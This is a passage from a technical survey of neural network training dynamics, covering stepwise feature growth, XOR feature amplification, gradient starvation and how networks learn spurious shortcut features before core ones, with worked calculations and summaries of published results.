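In an experiment with six neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs, the loss dropped at the times this calculation predicts. The network needs few neurons to fit all the data. A given neuron has the right sign for a given example and is active on it with probability 1/4, so with 1,000 examples and 40 neurons, the chance that at least one example has no suitable neuron is at most about 1%. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n neurons fit nearly all of n examples. If the labels are ±1, the final sum of all squared weights is, with high probability, at most five times the minimum needed to fit the data.

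The stepwise picture is largely unproved outside such special cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving that these jumps occur throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

Diagonal linear networks are an exception because they can be analysed at any depth. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses a coefficient's growth time as a distance divided by a speed, for the squared loss and vanishing initialisation. The speed is the correlation between the input coordinate and the target. With three layers, the distance depends on the coordinate's initial weights, and doubling all three halves the time, however small the overall scale. With two layers, differences in the initial weights only change a logarithm, and their effect disappears as the scale goes to zero.

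The same distances determine which exact fit training reaches. It is the one with the smallest sum of coefficient sizes, each multiplied by its coordinate's distance. A coordinate that starts with a large distance therefore needs a larger advantage in correlation to be used.

### How the start sets each neuron's final share

When several neurons settle in the same direction, they grow at the same rate, and differences from the start of training persist. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* proves this for a network that learns a linear function βθ·x, where θ has length 1, from Gaussian inputs. Training uses the squared loss and updates both layers on one example at a time.

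In this problem all neurons have the same D, averaged over the input distribution. The vector (θ·x)x is the same for x and −x, and a neuron is active on exactly one of the two, so D is half the full average whatever the neuron's direction. Positive neurons turn to θ and negative ones to −θ, all at the same rate. What differs is the part of each neuron that grows, which at the start is

(|a_j| + s_j θ·w_j)/2.

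A neuron's share is its value of |a_j|‖w_j‖ divided by the total over neurons with the same sign. By the end of alignment, the shares are almost exactly proportional to the squares of these initial growing parts, and they barely change while the network fits the function. For balanced neurons the growing part is r_0 cos²(φ/2), so a neuron that starts 60° from its final direction ends up with nine times the share of one of the same initial size that starts at 120°.

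The experiments used 20 input dimensions, widths of 4, 16 and 64, and 20 runs at each width. All neurons started with the same |a_j|‖w_j‖, but their final shares were unequal. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width. These shares describe how the network's output is divided among its neurons. The loss does not determine them, because once the neurons are aligned, any division with the same totals gives the same function.

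### From squared loss to exponential loss

The proofs for orthogonal data and diagonal networks, the theorem on shares and the derivation of Alternating Gradient Flows all assume the squared loss. With labels of ±1, the squared and exponential losses agree at zero output, so the growth law, the early rates and the prediction of which neuron grows first carry over to the exponential loss. The early calculation of shares also carries over if the labels are the sign of θ·x, because y x is then still the same for x and −x. Neurons with the same direction and active set keep the ratio of their norms under either loss.

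Training under the squared and exponential losses begins to differ once examples are partly fitted. Under the squared loss, a fitted example has zero residual and the active neurons stop growing at finite norms. Under the exponential loss, the example weight stays positive, so the active neurons keep growing and the network never reaches an exact saddle during training.

The loss curve can still look like a staircase. In the two-cluster example with opposite labels, the loss at time 18 is 0.31, and more than 90% of it comes from the small cluster. By then, the large cluster causes little further growth in small neurons. A dormant neuron aligned with the large cluster grows by the same factor as the active neuron, whose norm rises only from 1 at time 10.8 to 2.5 at time 100.

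However, the order in which later neurons grow can change. Suppose the neuron active on both clusters with the same label has reached norm 1 in its early direction while the other neurons are still negligible. The margins are then 0.92 on the large cluster and 0.39 on the small one.

| Loss | Weight on large cluster | Weight on small cluster | Rate of neuron on large cluster only | Rate of neuron on small cluster only |
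|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The neuron on the small cluster now grows three times as fast as the one on the large cluster under the squared loss, but it still grows more slowly under the exponential loss. Calculating activation times from squared-loss residuals can therefore give the wrong order for later features in a classifier trained on the exponential loss, even when the first feature is correct.

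## What the first gradient steps do in the XOR problem

A linear classifier can separate most of the classification data discussed so far but not the XOR data, so the network has to learn directions that no linear classifier would use. The inputs form four equally large clusters in d dimensions, centred at μ_1, −μ_1, μ_2 and −μ_2, where μ_1 and μ_2 are orthogonal vectors of equal length. The clusters at ±μ_1 have label +1 and those at ±μ_2 have label −1. The problem is named after "exclusive or" because the label depends only on whether an input's coordinates along the diagonals μ_1 + μ_2 and μ_1 − μ_2 have the same sign.

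A classifier of the form sign(w·x) does no better than guessing, because it makes opposite predictions for x and −x, while opposite clusters share a label. Adding a constant term would let it classify three of the four clusters correctly, but the networks in this section have none. Four ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem, because they can compute |μ_1·x| − |μ_2·x|, which has the right sign at all four centres.

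If the centres have length 1 and each cluster shrinks to a point, the correlation function from early alignment is

G(v) = (|v·μ_1| − |v·μ_2|)/4.

Positive neurons should therefore turn toward μ_1 or −μ_1 and negative neurons toward μ_2 or −μ_2, and all four directions have the same growth rate. These directions are hard to find because, in 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 1/√d = 0.01 with μ_1, and noise within the clusters can hide a correlation that small.

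### From a slight lean to strong alignment

A positive neuron in 10,000 dimensions might have v·μ_1 = 0.0025 and v·μ_2 = 0.001. If the noise in each cluster is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.005 per coordinate, a noise vector has length about 0.5. For inputs from the cluster at μ_1, v·x then has mean 0.0025 and standard deviation 0.005. It is positive for 69% of these inputs and for 31% of those from the cluster at −μ_1. It is positive for 58% of inputs from the cluster at μ_2 and 42% from the cluster at −μ_2.

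If the neuron were active on equal shares of two opposite clusters, their pushes would cancel. Here the first pair leaves a surplus of 38 percentage points and the second a surplus of 16. Each cluster holds a quarter of the data, and every example has a logistic weight of 1/2 at the start. In units of the step size times the outgoing weight, the first step on the average loss moves w by about

0.048 μ_1 − 0.020 μ_2.

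With 5,000 examples, the noise averages out to a vector of length about 0.0025. If the initial w is much shorter than this step, the neuron's correlation with μ_1 rises from 0.0025 to 0.92. The neuron is then active on the whole cluster at μ_1 and on none of the opposite cluster.

The neuron now also has a component along −μ_2, the centre of a cluster with the wrong label for it. The next steps keep this component small, because the neuron is active on whichever of the two negative clusters the component points towards, and the gradient from that cluster shrinks it.

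| Step | Component along μ_1 | Component along μ_2 | Correlation with μ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | −0.020 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.298 | −0.020 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.423 | 0.105 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.548 | −0.020 | 0.999 |

The component along μ_1 grows by 1/8 at every step after the first, while the component along μ_2 only jumps back and forth. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, every push is multiplied by 0.7 on average, which doesn't change the direction of the first step.

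### Random feature amplification

*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss works this way. Each step uses all n examples and updates only the first layer of a ReLU network with h neurons. Half of the outgoing weights are fixed at 1/√h and the other half at −1/√h. The centres have length 1, and the noise comes from a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

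The assumptions involve a large constant C:

- The noise variance per coordinate is at most 1/(C²d), so a typical noise vector is no longer than about 1/C.
- The share ρ of wrong labels is at most 1/C. An adversary may choose which labels are wrong.
- The step size η lies between 1/(2√C) and 1/√C.
- The initial weights have variance at most 1/(C⁴hd), which makes each neuron's initial vector much shorter than its first step. They can be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

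The width need only exceed a constant that depends on the allowed failure probability, and the number of examples need only grow with the logarithm of the width.

At the start, nearly all positive neurons have a correlation of at least a constant times 1/√d with either μ_1 or −μ_1, and either one is useful. The same holds for negative neurons and ±μ_2. The noise within a cluster, measured along the neuron's direction, is at most of order 1/√d, so this correlation makes the neuron active on clearly more than half of one cluster. One gradient step then raises the correlation from order 1/√d to a constant that does not depend on d. In the remaining steps, the component along that centre keeps growing, while the component along the other pair of centres never exceeds 3η/√h.

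A single step can do this because, with fixed outgoing weights, neurons with tiny initial norms turn very quickly.

Training stops after 1 + 1/(4η) steps, which is six steps for η = 0.05. With high probability, the network then predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Test labels are also wrong at rate ρ, and the test error measured against them is at most ρ plus a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), a bound that does not grow with d. Here δ sets the failure probability.

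The paper illustrates the resulting classifier with 5,000 examples in the plane, 500 neurons, 15% flipped labels and a step size of 0.05. The cluster variance is 1/50 per coordinate, so each centre is five standard deviations from the ideal boundary. After 3,000 steps, the network classified all the clean examples correctly and none of the flipped ones, with a simple boundary between the clusters. The theorem covers only six steps, so its stopping rule is probably much stricter than necessary in easy cases. In two dimensions, random neurons already have large correlations with the centres, so this run does not test the amplification itself.

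### Why the proof stops early

Stopping early keeps the example weights comparable. Up to the stopping time, the norm of the first layer is at most 1 and every output is at most 2 in absolute value. Each logistic weight is therefore between 0.12 and 0.88, so a mislabelled example counts at most about 7.4 times as much as a clean one. If mislabelled examples are rare enough, the clean examples in each cluster still determine the direction in which its neurons move.

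The actual weights are much closer together than this. In the worked example, the margins at the stopping time are only about 0.008, which gives clean examples a weight of 0.498 and mislabelled ones 0.502. The squared loss would produce almost the same steps, so in this phase neither the amplification nor the insensitivity to wrong labels depends on an exponential tail.

This changes once the outputs are large. Suppose the network gives the same output to every input in a cluster, and 15% of the labels there are wrong. When the margin of the clean examples reaches log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, each mislabelled example has 5.7 times the weight of a clean one, and the two groups' gradients cancel. After that, gradient descent can reduce the loss on this cluster only by giving its members different outputs, which means fitting their individual noise.

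Frei and colleagues trained networks of 400 neurons past this point, again with 15% flipped labels. With many more examples than dimensions, test accuracy fell once the network began to fit the wrong labels. With many more dimensions than examples, accuracy stayed at 85%, the best possible, even after the network had fitted every training label. The high-dimensional case resembles the benign overfitting described earlier, but the theorem does not cover this later stage of training.

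Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, prove a result for the high-dimensional case with a much weaker signal. The noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, and d is at least a constant times n²‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the centres. The outgoing weights are again fixed, and gradient descent uses the full data set. After one step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but its test accuracy is close to 50%. Later, while still fitting all the training labels, it reaches almost perfect accuracy on clean test data. This delayed improvement in test accuracy is known as grokking.

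The first step fails here because a neuron's initial alignment with a cluster centre is too small compared with the noise. On average, it adds less than one active example to a cluster, whereas the numbers of active examples in opposite clusters differ by order √n by chance. The resulting network is close to a linear classifier, which cannot solve XOR. As in the earlier linear example, it fits the training labels using each input's noise vector. Over later steps, the neurons gradually align with the centres.

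The proof again depends on the ratio between any two example weights, which stays close to 1 for up to √n steps. The proof for two clusters with opposite labels needs only a constant bound on this ratio. Xu and colleagues give no guarantee beyond √n steps.

### Boolean inputs and two phases of training

In the Boolean version of XOR, every coordinate of x is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is −x_1x_2. The first two coordinates form four clusters, ±μ_1 and ±μ_2, where μ_1 = (1, −1) and μ_2 = (1, 1). The other d − 2 coordinates are noise with the same variance as x_1 and x_2. In 10,000 dimensions, a neuron with a correlation of 0.01 with the direction of μ_1 is active on only 50.6% of the points in the μ_1 cluster.

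Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary minibatch training can amplify even this lean. Each step uses a fresh random batch of examples and updates both layers, which start from a small, balanced initialization. The loss is twice the logistic loss, so every example has weight 1 when the network's output is zero.

Each input can be written as z + ξ, where z contains the first two coordinates and ξ the rest. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ are equally likely and have the same label. If |w·ξ| is larger than |w·z|, the neuron is active on both inputs or on neither, so in the first phase their contributions to the update along z cancel. A contribution remains only when |w·z| is larger, which happens with probability of about √(2/π) |w·z|/‖w‖. The average update along the useful direction is therefore proportional to the neuron's existing component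 in that direction.

For a balanced positive neuron, the component along μ_1 grows exponentially at a rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, while the component along μ_2 shrinks at the same rate. The μ_1 component takes about 11.5 units of time to grow a hundredfold, or roughly 1,150 steps of size 0.01. The neuron's total norm hardly changes at first because its initial growth rate is of order 1/d.

The example weights are only approximately equal here. The early outputs are of order one over a power of log d and disturb the weights by a similar amount, which is much larger than the useful push of order 1/√d. Glasgow shows that this disturbance also mostly cancels between z + ξ and −z + ξ. For a substantial share of the neurons, the remainder in the first two coordinates is smaller than the useful push. At the end of this phase, each of the four centres has at least a tenth of all neurons pointing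 strongly towards it.

In the second phase, the outputs are large enough for the example weights to matter. The layers grow multiplicatively, and neurons aligned with a cluster centre grow at a relative rate proportional to the example weight there. The cluster with the smallest margin therefore has the fastest relative growth, which balances the features. If two clusters have margins of 0.5 and 2, their logistic weights are 0.38 and 0.12, so the smaller margin grows 3.2 times as fast in relative terms. The larger margin still gains slightly more in absolute terms, so the gap can widen for a while even as the ratio falls. At margins of 1 and 3, the smaller one also gains more in absolute terms.

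Training both layers also keeps the remaining neurons negligible, because it makes growth multiplicative and the aligned neurons grow faster. With fixed outgoing weights, both groups could grow linearly at similar rates, and Glasgow's proof would fail. Frei and colleagues can fix the outgoing weights because nearly all their neurons align in the first step.

The whole process takes on the order of log(d)/η steps. With batches slightly larger than d, the total number of examples is d times a power of log d, and the expected loss on new inputs tends to zero as d grows. Lazy training needs on the order of d² examples for the same task. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) extends the two-phase analysis to data with an added linear shortcut, which the network learns first.

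### Clusters that touch

The Boolean clusters are a fixed distance apart in the first two coordinates. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) replace them with standard Gaussian inputs labeled by −sign(x_1x_2), so the classes meet along the two axes of the (x_1, x_2) plane. About 15% of inputs lie within 0.1 of an axis, and inputs can lie arbitrarily close to one. Training is much the same as in the Boolean case. Both layers start from small, balanced weights and are updated on fresh minibatches.

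With Gaussian inputs, the useful component of a neuron first grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, where 0.25 is the rounded value of √2/π^(3/2). This rate is 2/π times the rate for Boolean inputs, because the average of |x_1x_2| is 2/π for Gaussian inputs and 1 for Boolean ones. A hundredfold increase therefore takes 18 units of time instead of 11.5.

Once the useful component is comparable in size to the rest of the neuron, neurons grow at different rates. Braun and Imaizumi therefore group them into four blocks by the sign of the outgoing weight and the side towards which each neuron first leaned. The mass of a block is the average of |a_j| times the size of the useful component. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees and swapping the labels leaves the problem unchanged, so the blocks have the same expected growth. When each block contains many neurons, the block masses stay nearly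 equal even though individual neurons differ.

When all four blocks have mass N, the network's output is close to N(|μ_1·x| − |μ_2·x|), with μ_1 and μ_2 now scaled to length 1. The margin of an input is √2 N times its distance from the nearest axis. With N = 10, an input at distance 1 has a margin of 14 and almost no weight, while one at distance 0.01 has a margin of 0.14 and nearly its full initial weight. As N grows, the inputs that still affect training lie closer and closer to the axes.

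The push on each block is an average over all inputs, weighted by their example weights. It shrinks as N grows, but the proof shows that it is at least a constant times 1/N³, so N keeps growing. The analysis follows training until N is of order log log d, when the expected loss is at most of order 1/√(log log d) and training has used a total of d times a power of log d examples. Apart from an unknown constant factor, this bound falls only from 0.62 to 0.43 as d rises from a million to 10^100. The rate is slow because of inputs close to the axes. The network correctly classifies an input at any fixed distance from both axes with probability approaching 1.

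In a simulation with 600 dimensions, 400 neurons and 82,000 new examples per step, the neurons aligned with the four directions, and the blocks grew at similar rates. Flipping 5% of the labels in a smaller simulation clearly worsened the test loss but moved the boundary only slightly. Unequal variances along μ_1 and μ_2 left the boundary intact but made the neurons' directions disordered. The clear separation into four blocks therefore depends partly on the symmetry of the inputs.

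### One large step or many small ones

| Analysis | Inputs | Trained layers | Data per step | Number of steps | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Clusters with little noise | First | All n examples | 1 + 1/(4η) | Small constant share |
| Xu and colleagues | Clusters with strong noise, d much larger than n | First | All n examples | Up to √n | Small constant share |
| Glasgow | Boolean | Both | Fresh batch, slightly more than d | Order log(d)/η | None |
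| Braun and Imaizumi | Gaussian, classes touch | Both | Fresh batch, slightly more than d | A power of log d | None |

The amount of noise largely explains why amplification takes one step in Frei and colleagues' analysis and many in Glasgow's. With low-noise clusters, the useful push in the first step has constant size and the averaged noise has length of order 1/√n or less, so a moderate number of examples is enough for the push to dominate. With Boolean inputs, the useful push is only of order 1/√d, while the averaged noise has length of order √(d/n), so n would have to be of order d² or more for a single large step to align a neuron. Glasgow notes that earlier analyses based on one first-layer step require at least that many examples for problems of this kind.

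Many small steps can use less data because the noise in each step only has to be small along the two useful directions, rather than in every direction. For a batch of b examples, the noise along these two directions is of order 1/√b, which is smaller than the useful push once b is somewhat larger than d. The noise in the other directions changes from batch to batch and mostly averages out, while the useful pushes add up.

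That argument relies on drawing a fresh batch at each step, so that new examples are independent of the current weights and the network cannot lower its loss by memorising individual inputs. If training reused a fixed data set, the usual proof would require the average gradient on that data to be close to its expected value for all possible weights at once. Glasgow points out that this takes on the order of d² examples in the Boolean problem. A proof for repeated passes over a smaller data set would therefore need a different method.

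## How the first feature learned slows the others

Once a network has learned one useful feature, other features often lag far behind, for two separate reasons. First, in a layered network, a feature's weights grow at a rate proportional to their current size, so an early lead widens even if every example keeps its full weight in the gradient. Second, a feature that fits an example lowers that example's weight, which leaves less gradient for the example's other features. The second effect also occurs in linear classifiers, which have only one layer.

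### A lead that does not depend on the loss

Multiplicative growth appears on its own in a two-layer diagonal linear network, f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2. Suppose every example has yx = (1, r) with r below 1, so both coordinates always agree with the label but the second is weaker. All examples then have the same margin and the same example weight g. If the weights are balanced, the coefficients a_1 w_1 (fast) and a_2 w_2 (slow) follow

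d log(fast)/dt = 2g and d log(slow)/dt = 2rg.

The ratio of these rates is r at every moment, whatever g is. If both coefficients start at u_0, then

slow/u_0 = (fast/u_0)^r.

With u_0 = 10^(−6) and r = 0.5, the slow coefficient is 0.0022 when the fast one reaches 5. A linear classifier that starts from zero moves along (1, 0.5), so its slow coefficient would be 2.5 when its fast one reaches 5.

As in the earlier example with squared parameters, the loss affects only how fast training moves along this curve. Under the squared loss, training stops with the fast coefficient near 1 and the slow one at 0.001. Under the exponential loss, both keep growing, but the slow coefficient reaches 1 only when the fast one is at a million and the loss is about e^(−1,000,000).

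The gap arises because each feature has its own pair of weights. A single ReLU neuron that is active on all these examples turns towards (1, 0.5) and then responds to both features in that proportion, however small it was at the start.

### Less gradient from fitted examples

A linear classifier with the exponential loss shows the effect of the example weights alone. Once the fast feature gives an example a margin of 3, the example's weight is e^(−3), about 5% of its original value. If all examples contain the same features in the same proportions, this drop in weight slows every feature equally, and the ratio between them does not change. The ratio changes when a feature appears in only some of the examples.

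Suppose 90% of the examples have yx = (1, 0) and 10% have yx = (1, 1). The first feature is common and the second rare, and neither is ever misleading. If A and B are their coefficients, gradient flow from zero on the average loss gives

A = B + 9(e^B − 1).

With constant example weights, B would always be a tenth of A, because the rare feature occurs a tenth as often. The falling weights reduce B further. B is 0.27 when A is 3, and 0.71 when A is 10. B takes about 15 million units of time to reach 1. If the rare examples did not contain the common feature, it would take 17 units.

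### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on the logistic loss. All examples of one class contain a feature x_1, a fraction q of them also contain x_2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. The proof assumes that inputs from the same class have positive inner products, that inputs from different classes do not, and that each neuron starts out active on only one class.

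Suppose training stops as soon as the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to the correct label on every example of the class. An input that contains only x_2 then has a margin of at most q log((1 − δ)/δ). With q = 0.1 and 1 − δ = 99.99%, the network assigns the correct label a probability of at most 72% on such an input, even though x_2 identifies the class perfectly. With q = 0.01, the limit is 52%.

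The two features share the same neurons and therefore the same outgoing weights, so multiplicative growth does not favour either. The bound mostly reflects frequency, since constant example weights would also give a ratio of q between the two margins. In the linear calculation, when the common feature's margin reaches 9.2, the rare feature's margin is 0.67 with falling example weights, compared with 0.92 with constant ones.

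The same paper analyses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), under which an example keeps its full weight until its margin m reaches 1 and has none after that. When the network's weights are balanced, its output grows exponentially until that point, so the multiplicative effect again appears even though the example weights don't fall gradually.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the photographs of dogs in an experiment and darkened all those of cats. A standard deep network classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing. The network clearly relied on brightness, but the experiment doesn't show which mechanism was responsible, because a multiplicative lead for brightness would have produced the same failure.

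### Starvation at the end of training

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines gradient starvation by the final solution instead of the speed of learning. The paper's network is wide enough to train lazily, so it is linear in its weights. The objective is the logistic loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights that gives training a finite optimum. A feature is a principal direction of the examples' gradients after each gradient is multiplied by its example's label. The network's response to a feature is a weighted sum of the margins. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 at the optimum.

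The theorem covers two features and two examples, where each example consists mostly of one feature with a little of the other. If feature 1 is the stronger, making it even stronger reduces the response to feature 2. The proof relies on approximations for small example weights and weak mixing, but the effect also appears with stronger mixing. The paper illustrates this with examples that contain the features in the proportions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). With a weight-decay coefficient of 1 and feature 2 at strength 2, raising the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 increases the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16. The two example weights fall from 0.26 each to 0.06 and 0.09, which leaves less gradient for feature 2.

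In one simulation, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons learns to separate two classes of points in the plane that form interlocking crescents. If no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that follows the crescents. Shifting the points slightly opens a straight gap of width 0.1 between the classes. The network then separates them almost entirely by their horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to some of the points. Longer training does not produce a curved boundary, and neither does weight decay, other standard regularisers or a different optimiser.

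### A penalty on the outputs

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs. For one example with margin m, the objective becomes log(1 + e^(−m)) + κm²/2. If the network is flexible enough to choose each output separately, every margin settles at the same value, where the example weight equals κm. For κ = 0.1, that value is about 1.6. Past that value, more confidence on an example no longer lowers the objective. On the crescents, the network trained with this penalty learned a curved boundary.

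Three experiments tested the penalty on images:

- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it left ordinary test accuracy almost unchanged (92.8% without it, 92.9% with it). On images altered slightly to fool the network, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 67.7%.
- In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and the penalty 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.
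- In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

The Colored MNIST network trained with the penalty still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained with and without the penalty were each right 9.4% of the time, as expected if they followed colour. The network trained with the penalty was much less confident, so the digit's shape could override the colour when both were present.

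These gains required knowledge of the problem. The researchers tuned the settings for Colored MNIST on the test environment, as was usual for that benchmark. For CelebA, they added four settings and chose their values for accuracy on the worst group. The penalty does not help with every kind of starvation. In the linear example with a common and a rare feature, equal margins require A = A + B, so the penalty drives B, the rare feature's coefficient, to zero.

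### Examples that contradict the first feature

In Colored MNIST, some training images have the "wrong" colour for their label, and these examples counteract starvation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but has no real connection with the task. The shortcut is right on the majority group of examples and wrong on the minority group, which makes up a share p of the data. As the network learns the shortcut, majority examples lose weight and minority examples gain it.

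Suppose a linear classifier has coefficient S on the shortcut and a coefficient still near zero on a core feature, which is right on every example. The margin is then S on the examples the shortcut gets right and −S on the fraction p it gets wrong. Under the exponential loss, the gradient on the shortcut is (1 − p)e^(−S) − pe^S, which reaches zero at S = ½ log((1 − p)/p). The gradient on the core feature is the sum of the same two terms, (1 − p)e^(−S) + pe^S. It falls from 1 at the start to 2√(p(1 − p)) when the shortcut's gradient reaches zero.

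Under the logistic loss, a minority example's weight can at most double, so the shortcut has to grow to log((1 − p)/p), twice as far as under the exponential loss, before the two groups balance. The gradient on the core feature is then 4p(1 − p) of its initial value, the square of the fraction that remains under the exponential loss.

| Minority share | Shortcut at balance, exponential | Shortcut at balance, logistic | Core gradient left, exponential | Core gradient left, logistic |
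|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 60% | 36% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 6.3% | 0.4% |

Without a minority, the gradient on the core feature would keep shrinking towards zero. A small minority therefore helps much more under the exponential loss. But mislabelled examples gain weight in the same way, and they push against both the core feature and the shortcut.

Under the exponential loss, the shortcut's coefficient stays at its balance point, half of log((1 − p)/p), as the core feature's coefficient grows, because the extra margin scales every example's weight by the same factor. Under the logistic loss, the shortcut's coefficient gradually falls to the same value. The classifier never drops the shortcut, but the core feature's coefficient keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger.

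### A shortcut learned before XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved how a shortcut affects a network that has to learn a nonlinear feature. They used Glasgow's setup (Boolean XOR inputs, logistic loss, and both layers trained on fresh batches from a small, balanced initialization) but made a third coordinate, x_3, agree with the label on a fraction 1 − p of the examples.

The shortcut has a head start because it is linear. The gradient pushes a neuron towards x_3 in proportion to its outgoing weight, even if the neuron has no component along x_3 yet. The push towards the XOR directions is proportional to the component the neuron already has, which is only about 1/√d of its norm. For step size η and initial scale θ, training has three phases:

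1. Within about √(log d / d)/η steps, every neuron's x_3 component takes the sign of its outgoing weight.
2. Over about log log d/η further steps, that component grows exponentially until the network predicts almost entirely from x_3. The XOR component also grows by a constant factor per unit of time, but from a much lower level.
3. For most of the run, about (log d/log log d + log(1/θ))/η steps, the shortcut grows more and more slowly while the XOR component stays tiny.

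After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to zero on the minority group as d grows. This happens partly because example weights are low, and partly because a neuron dominated by x_3 switches on or off according to x_3 alone, so inputs with opposite values of (x_1, x_2) cancel in its XOR update.

The last phase requires p to be much smaller than 1/log d. By the end of the run, the margins have grown to about log log d, and a majority example's weight has fallen to around 1/log d. A larger minority would already have stopped the shortcut's growth by then, so the theorem covers only the period before the minority could counteract the shortcut.

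For a constant p, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model with a single neuron, whose outgoing weight equals its shortcut component. Once the shortcut has reached its balance point, the XOR component grows exponentially. If we double the logistic loss so that all weights start at 1, its growth rate is

4p(1 − p) log((1 − p)/p).

The same calculation for the exponential loss gives √(p(1 − p)) log((1 − p)/p). At these rates, the XOR component takes the following times to grow a thousandfold.

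| Minority share | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 15 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 250 |

With a 10% minority, the logistic loss is slightly faster because the shortcut settles at a higher value, which also raises the outgoing weight. For smaller minorities, the exponential loss is much faster. These times are only a rough guide because the model uses an upper bound on the growth of the XOR component as if it were exact.

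Simulations with 100 dimensions and ten neurons are consistent with the general picture. With a minority share of 0.1, the shortcut dominated and the XOR component remained small. With larger shares, the shortcut grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The neurons split into two groups, one with a large XOR component and a small shortcut component, and the other with the reverse. The XOR group contained more neurons when the minority share was larger. Shortcut neurons remained even in runs where the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples correctly.

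The theory covers only Boolean inputs with one shortcut and one signal. It also depends on fresh data, so the network cannot memorise the minority examples.

### Finding the minority early

Some methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts use the fact that networks learn shortcuts first. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong and trains a second network with extra weight on them. The errors are useful only if most of them come from the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first run must therefore last at least until the shortcut dominates, which in their setting takes about log log d/η steps. It must also end before the network learns the core feature, because the network then classifies the minority examples correctly. Their two groups of neurons also help explain why retraining only the last layer on suitable data can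 be enough. Some neurons may already represent the core feature, so retraining only has to increase their influence on the output.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculate the early margins of both groups for a very wide network that trains lazily on the logistic loss. One part of the network processes the core feature, with strength β_c, and a separate part the shortcut, with strength β_s. The expected margins start at zero and change at the rates

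- majority: ½[β_c + (1 − 2p)β_s]
- minority: ½[β_c − (1 − 2p)β_s].

If (1 − 2p)β_s is larger than β_c, the minority margins become negative at first and the loss on these examples rises above its initial value of log 2. For this to happen, the shortcut has to be only slightly stronger than the core feature when the minority is 0.5% of the data, but more than twice as strong when it is 25%.

The majority margins rise at a slowing rate from the start. If the shortcut is strong enough, the minority margins also fall at a slowing rate from the start, because the changing example weights slow the shortcut's growth. With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and p = 0.1, the minority margins fall to about −0.2 at time 2 and become positive again at about time 6. A method that identifies the minority by its errors has to do so while these margins are negative. The model is lazy, so it leaves out multiplicative growth,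 which can prolong the delay.

A high loss can have other causes, such as an unusual or difficult core feature. Fazla and Hashemi therefore give each example two difficulty scores. They first train a network with extra weight on the examples it already fits best, which exaggerates the shortcut. They then train a second network to fit what the first cannot. An example's average loss during the first run is its score for the shortcut, and its average loss during the second is its score for the core feature. Finally, they select the examples that do not fit the shortcut, fill any remaining places with examples that do, and train an ordinary network on the selection.

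This used 10% of the training data and raised accuracy on the worst group from 81% to 92% on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. On a version of Colored MNIST with a 0.5% minority, worst-group accuracy rose from 57% to 83%. Choosing the 10% with the highest values of a standard single error score gave 88% on Waterbirds but only 53% on Colored MNIST. On two other data sets, it did worse than a random choice.

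### Delay or exclusion

Whether a starved feature eventually catches up depends on how fast the examples' weights fall. Exponential-type losses never reduce a weight to zero, but if the weights fall fast enough, their total over training is still finite.

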